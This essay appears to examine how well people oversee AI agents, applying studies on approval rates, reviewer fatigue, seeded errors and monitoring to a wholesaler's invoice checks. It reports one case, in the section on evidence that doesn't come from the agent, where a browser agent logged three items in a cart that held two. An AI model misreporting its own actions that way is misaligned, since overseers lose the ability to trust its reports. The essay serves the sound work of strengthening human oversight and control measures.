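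Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the program was correct. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence seems to have come from having checked something. One participant ran two sets of tests and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the automatic checks, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code.

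An invoice clerk can make the same mistake. If the agent drafts a second payment for an invoice the firm has already paid, the supplier, price and quantity may all match the purchase order, so a clerk who compares them carefully has good reason to feel confident. The clerk would find the duplicate only by searching earlier payments.

After seeing their first-round results, participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28%. More of their checks were relevant to the task and they interpreted the results better, but they did not check more often. The feedback may have caused the improvement, though participants had also had practice and may have guessed that the tasks contained traps. The 39% is not a forecast for invoices, because the researchers chose the defects and participants had little to lose.

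### The shortcuts that experienced users take

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers who regularly use agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. These developers start overseeing an agent before it acts, by restricting what it can do and planning the task with it. They rarely watch it work. They put most of their effort into reviewing the result, which is hard because they didn't write the code and have to read it again after each correction.

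To save time, they use four shortcuts:

- They treat the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did.
- They treat passed tests as proof that the code is correct.
- They skim the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trust the agent on subjects they don't know well.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. The last one is still worrying, because people check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. At the wholesaler, a clerk might approve a draft because the agent's summary sounds sensible or a green tick appears beside the purchase order number. The interviews show that experienced people take such shortcuts, but not how many errors the shortcuts let through.

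### How often people approve what an agent asks

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People may think harder about a few large decisions than about hundreds of small ones, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

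Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate too, because most commands are safe. At the wholesaler, 2% of drafts are faulty, so a perfect clerk would approve 98% of them. A clerk who catches 42% of errors would approve 99.2%, and one who never looks would approve 100%. The firm can't tell these clerks apart by their approval rates unless it also knows which drafts were faulty.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission requests by including one clearly dangerous command in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

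The company published these figures to explain why it was making that automated check the default. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, and those who reached 50 requests may have differed from those who didn't. But even if people are several times more careful with their own systems, many would approve a dangerous command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

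Experienced Claude Code users rely less on approving each step. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to an earlier Anthropic study reported by The Decoder. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Moving from approvals to interruptions may be sensible for code that a developer can still correct, but not for payments.

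### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work, people practise it less and gradually lose the skill they need to judge it. Reviewing mostly correct output is also tiring, so they start to approve things without much thought. If developers train their systems on those approvals, the systems may get better at producing work that looks easy to approve.

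They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors, among other remedies. They also want reviewers to record their own view before seeing the agent's, and firms to stop rewarding reviewers for speed. Several of these measures have the advantage of not relying on reviewers to notice their own fatigue.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions. They have not tested their remedies on people who review agents' work, and much of their evidence comes from older automation or from AI that only writes text. The decline within sessions that Anthropic's test found is consistent with fatigue, but it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. The wholesaler could check for a lasting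 loss by having each clerk process 20 old invoices without the agent every quarter and comparing the results over time.

### How many hours the reviews take

At four minutes each, reviewing all 400 drafts takes about 27 hours of work a day, or nearly four clerks' full time. The 122 reviews in the tiered system take about eight hours. If there are eight errors a day, reviewing every draft would find about 3.4 of them at a catch rate of 42%, or 2.8 at 35%.

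These catch rates are only illustrations, loosely borrowed from the experiment by Wiles and colleagues. Nobody has measured either rate for invoices.

Clerks at the wholesaler currently spend about a minute on each draft, so they probably catch much less than 42%. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking with a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects. The chance of finding an error within t minutes is

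s(t) = 1 − e^(−t/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If four minutes gives a 42% chance, κ is about 7.3 minutes. One minute then gives a 13% chance, and eight minutes gives 66%.

| | One minute on every draft | Four minutes on every draft | Tiered review, four minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews a day | 400 | 400 | 122 |
| Hours a day | 7 | 27 | 8 |
| Errors found, out of 8 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
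| Errors found in the 80 larger or riskier drafts, out of 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The tiered system finds no more errors overall than the current one-minute checks, but it finds more than three times as many in the drafts where errors do the most harm. The table assumes that two reviewers of the same draft miss errors independently and that clerks look in the right places, so the real results would probably be worse. The experiment with hidden defects shows that people can spend extra minutes on a check that could not have found the error.

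In the lowest tier, clerks open 32 of the 320 small invoices. Each check has a 0.02 × 0.42 = 0.84% chance of finding an error, so the chance of finding at least one that day is

1 − (1 − 0.0084)^32 ≈ 24%.

Over five days and 160 checks, the chance is 74%. Even a week without a find is quite normal, so it does not mean the agent has stopped making mistakes.

The sample is still worth keeping because it can find errors that the firm's automatic rules didn't anticipate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the main American food assistance programme. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary reviews of other cases raised the number to 25. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but the reasoning also applies to invoices that the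 wholesaler's program sends to the lowest tier.

### Limiting each clerk's load

One developer quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that if a team produces more changes than its reviewers can evaluate, human review "becomes performative". Some teams refuse to review changes of more than 500 lines, according to *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026). Neither source tests whether limits help reviewers find more errors. The decline during Anthropic's sessions is stronger evidence for a limit, though it comes from a different task.

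The wholesaler could limit each clerk to 45 reviews a day, in three blocks of 15, with other work in between. Each clerk would then spend three hours a day reviewing, and 122 reviews would need three clerks. If more drafts arrive, the extra ones wait or another trained person helps, and nobody shortens the reviews to clear the queue. No study has established the right limit for invoices, but the firm can compare catch rates early and late in a block and adjust the limit.

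The choice of agent also affects how much work people must review, and accuracy alone doesn't show by how much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A firm comparing agents should therefore ask how much review each one needs.

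### Recording what the clerk checked

A box marked "checked" shows only that somebody clicked it. The record is more useful if the clerk types the last four digits of the account number from the original invoice, lists the earlier invoices they compared for duplicates, and notes any difference in price. The software can then compare the digits with those on file for the supplier.

The best evidence for requiring specific checks comes from Dissanayake and colleagues. In 35 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants made a check that could reveal it, and they fixed 26 of those defects. In the other 36 tasks, they fixed two. The check may not explain the whole difference, because better programmers may be more likely both to choose a good check and to fix the defect. But requiring specific checks in the review record should at least help clerks who wouldn't have thought of them.

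Nobody has tested such a record on people who review invoices. At 20 seconds per review, it would add about 40 minutes a day. Clerks can also start copying the digits from the agent's draft out of habit, so the field for those digits should start empty, and the draft's account number should stay hidden until the clerk has filled it in.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the agent

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three 12-person studies of an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. Some participants in the later studies accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

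The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. With so few participants, a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected. Reviewers would still need to check the actual cart, even with a clearer summary.

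The wholesaler's approval screen should therefore show the original invoice beside the supplier's record and the payment history. The agent's summary can appear after the clerk has entered the amount and account number. This order follows Mitchell and colleagues' recommendation that reviewers record their own view first, and it makes it harder for the clerk to simply agree with the agent.

Other AI models can help with a first check. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Clerks should therefore look for what is missing from a draft, such as a credit note or an agreed discount. Litvak didn't count false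 alarms, which would matter at the wholesaler because a clerk has to deal with each one.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws in their agents' work and measure the share that both automated monitors and human reviewers miss. A firm that uses agents can do the same on a smaller scale.

At the wholesaler, the internal auditor could add five faulty drafts a week to the clerks' queue, with errors such as duplicates, wrong prices and missing credit notes. The payment software must block all five, even if a clerk approves them. To test the checks on new bank details, the auditor can invent a supplier and put the auditor's own phone number on file, so that clerks don't call a real supplier about a fake invoice. Clerks should know that the firm plants errors, but not when, and should be told the same day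 which drafts were planted.

After ten weeks, clerks have reviewed 50 seeded errors. If they caught 21, the catch rate is 42%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 56%. With six clerks, each has seen only about eight errors, so one lucky find changes a clerk's score by 12 points, and the firm shouldn't rank clerks by these scores. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change how they work to score well. A clerk whose bonus depends on seeded errors might learn to recognise the auditor's style or flag almost everything, so the auditor should count false alarms too.

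The whole system catches a smaller share of errors in small invoices than the clerks do, because the clerks see only a sample. If the auditor plants an error in a random small invoice before the program draws its sample, the error has a 10% chance of reaching a clerk and then a 42% chance of being caught, or about 4% overall. A firm needs the clerks' rate to improve the reviews and the overall rate to estimate how many incorrect invoices it pays.

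Seeded errors may also keep reviewers alert, but probably not for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one. When a correct program came in between, they fixed one of 11. Only six people faced that second sequence, so this is weak evidence.

The firm should also tell clerks how often the agent is wrong. Lijo told an AI reviewer that errors in the drafts it was checking were a tenth as common as they really were. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts instead of none. The reviewer was a model, not a person, but a clerk who thinks the agent is nearly perfect also has little reason to look closely.

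### Hiding names and job titles

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. For each piece, a randomly assigned label described the author as junior or very senior, and as having used AI or not. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, but engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the label said the author was junior.

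Nearly 98% of these engineers themselves used AI to write code, so the AI label might matter more in groups where fewer people do. The study measured ratings and comment counts, but not the share of planted bugs that engineers found.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 participants looked at code for longer when it was labelled as AI-generated, by up to 60% for complex code. But their eye movements were no more thorough, and the experiment didn't measure whether participants found more faults.

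Neither study called the AI an employee, and the titles in the Microsoft study belonged to people. Still, a firm has little to lose by removing the preparer's name, photograph and job title from the approval screen, whether the preparer is a person or an agent. The title "Senior accounts specialist" doesn't help a clerk judge whether an account number is right. The case for removal doesn't extend to the line "Drafted by AI software", which may make clerks examine the draft for longer and reminds them that nobody has checked it yet.

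### Asking for a second review after the first

Some managers in the Wiles experiment found fewer errors but asked for extra review more often. To keep requests for help from replacing the first check, the wholesaler can require clerks to complete their record before they escalate a draft. Clerks should also write down a question, such as "The price is 8% above the purchase order. Did purchasing agree to this?"

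No study has tested this rule. It adds little work, since the clerk has to do the first check anyway, and the second reviewer starts with a specific problem. Suspected fraud is an exception, and the clerk should stop the payment and report it at once. The firm shouldn't penalise clerks for asking for a second review, but it should plan for the extra work. If clerks escalate a fifth of the 102 drafts that need only one review, that adds about 20 reviews, or 80 minutes a day. Where two reviews are compulsory, the second clerk should record an answer before seeing the first clerk's.

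### Testing for framing effects in the firm

A firm doesn't have to guess whether a label affects its own reviewers. It can give them the same documents under different labels and compare catch rates:

1. The auditor collects old invoices, plants errors in some drafts and leaves others correct, so that the test also measures false alarms.
2. Each draft exists in two versions that differ only in the label, such as "Drafted by invoice software" and "Drafted by Kevin, accounts payable associate".
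3. A program decides at random which clerk sees which version. Every error appears equally often under both labels, because some errors are much easier to find than others.
4. All clerks get the same instructions and the same time.
5. Before the test starts, the auditor writes down the main measure, the number of errors and the method of analysis.
6. Someone who cannot see the labels marks the results. Afterwards, the auditor explains the purpose to the clerks.

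Each clerk can see one label or both. If clerks see both, differences in skill between them matter less, but they are more likely to guess what the test is about.

The test needs a lot of errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from catch rate p₁ to p₂ at the 5% significance level, the number of seeded errors per label is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For a fall from 42% to 35%, this gives about 750 per label, or 1,500 in total.

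The formula treats every error as independent, but some clerks catch more errors than others. If each clerk sees only one label, the firm should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors each clerk reviews and ρ measures how similar the results from the same clerk are. With 25 errors per clerk and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 2.2, so the test needs about 1,650 errors and 66 clerks per label.

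Even a test with 1,500 errors is too large for the wholesaler. If a quarter of the test drafts are faulty, it needs 6,000 drafts, which take 400 hours to review. A bank could divide those hours among 200 reviewers at two hours each, but the wholesaler's six clerks would need almost 67 hours each. With a more realistic 100 errors per label, the wholesaler could reliably detect only a fall from 42% to about 23%. It could pool its results with similar firms that run the same test.

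The right response depends on the size of the difference and on how precisely the test measured it. With 750 independent errors per label, the margin of error on the difference is about five percentage points either way.

| Result | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| Clearly fewer errors found under the employee label | Remove the name and title wherever reviewers see them, then run the test again with the new screen. |
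| Little difference, with a narrow margin of error | Leave the label alone and work on load, evidence and training. |
| Little difference, with a wide margin of error | Treat the question as open. Use the plain label in the meantime, since it costs nothing, and collect more data. |
| Clearly more errors found under the employee label | Check that false alarms haven't risen too, and repeat the test. If the result holds, keep that label on the approval screen. |
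| Few errors found under either label | Improve the review itself before changing any labels. |

The last result can occur with any of the others. If clerks find 42% of errors under one label and 40% under the other, the firm should worry mainly that they miss at least 58% under either label.
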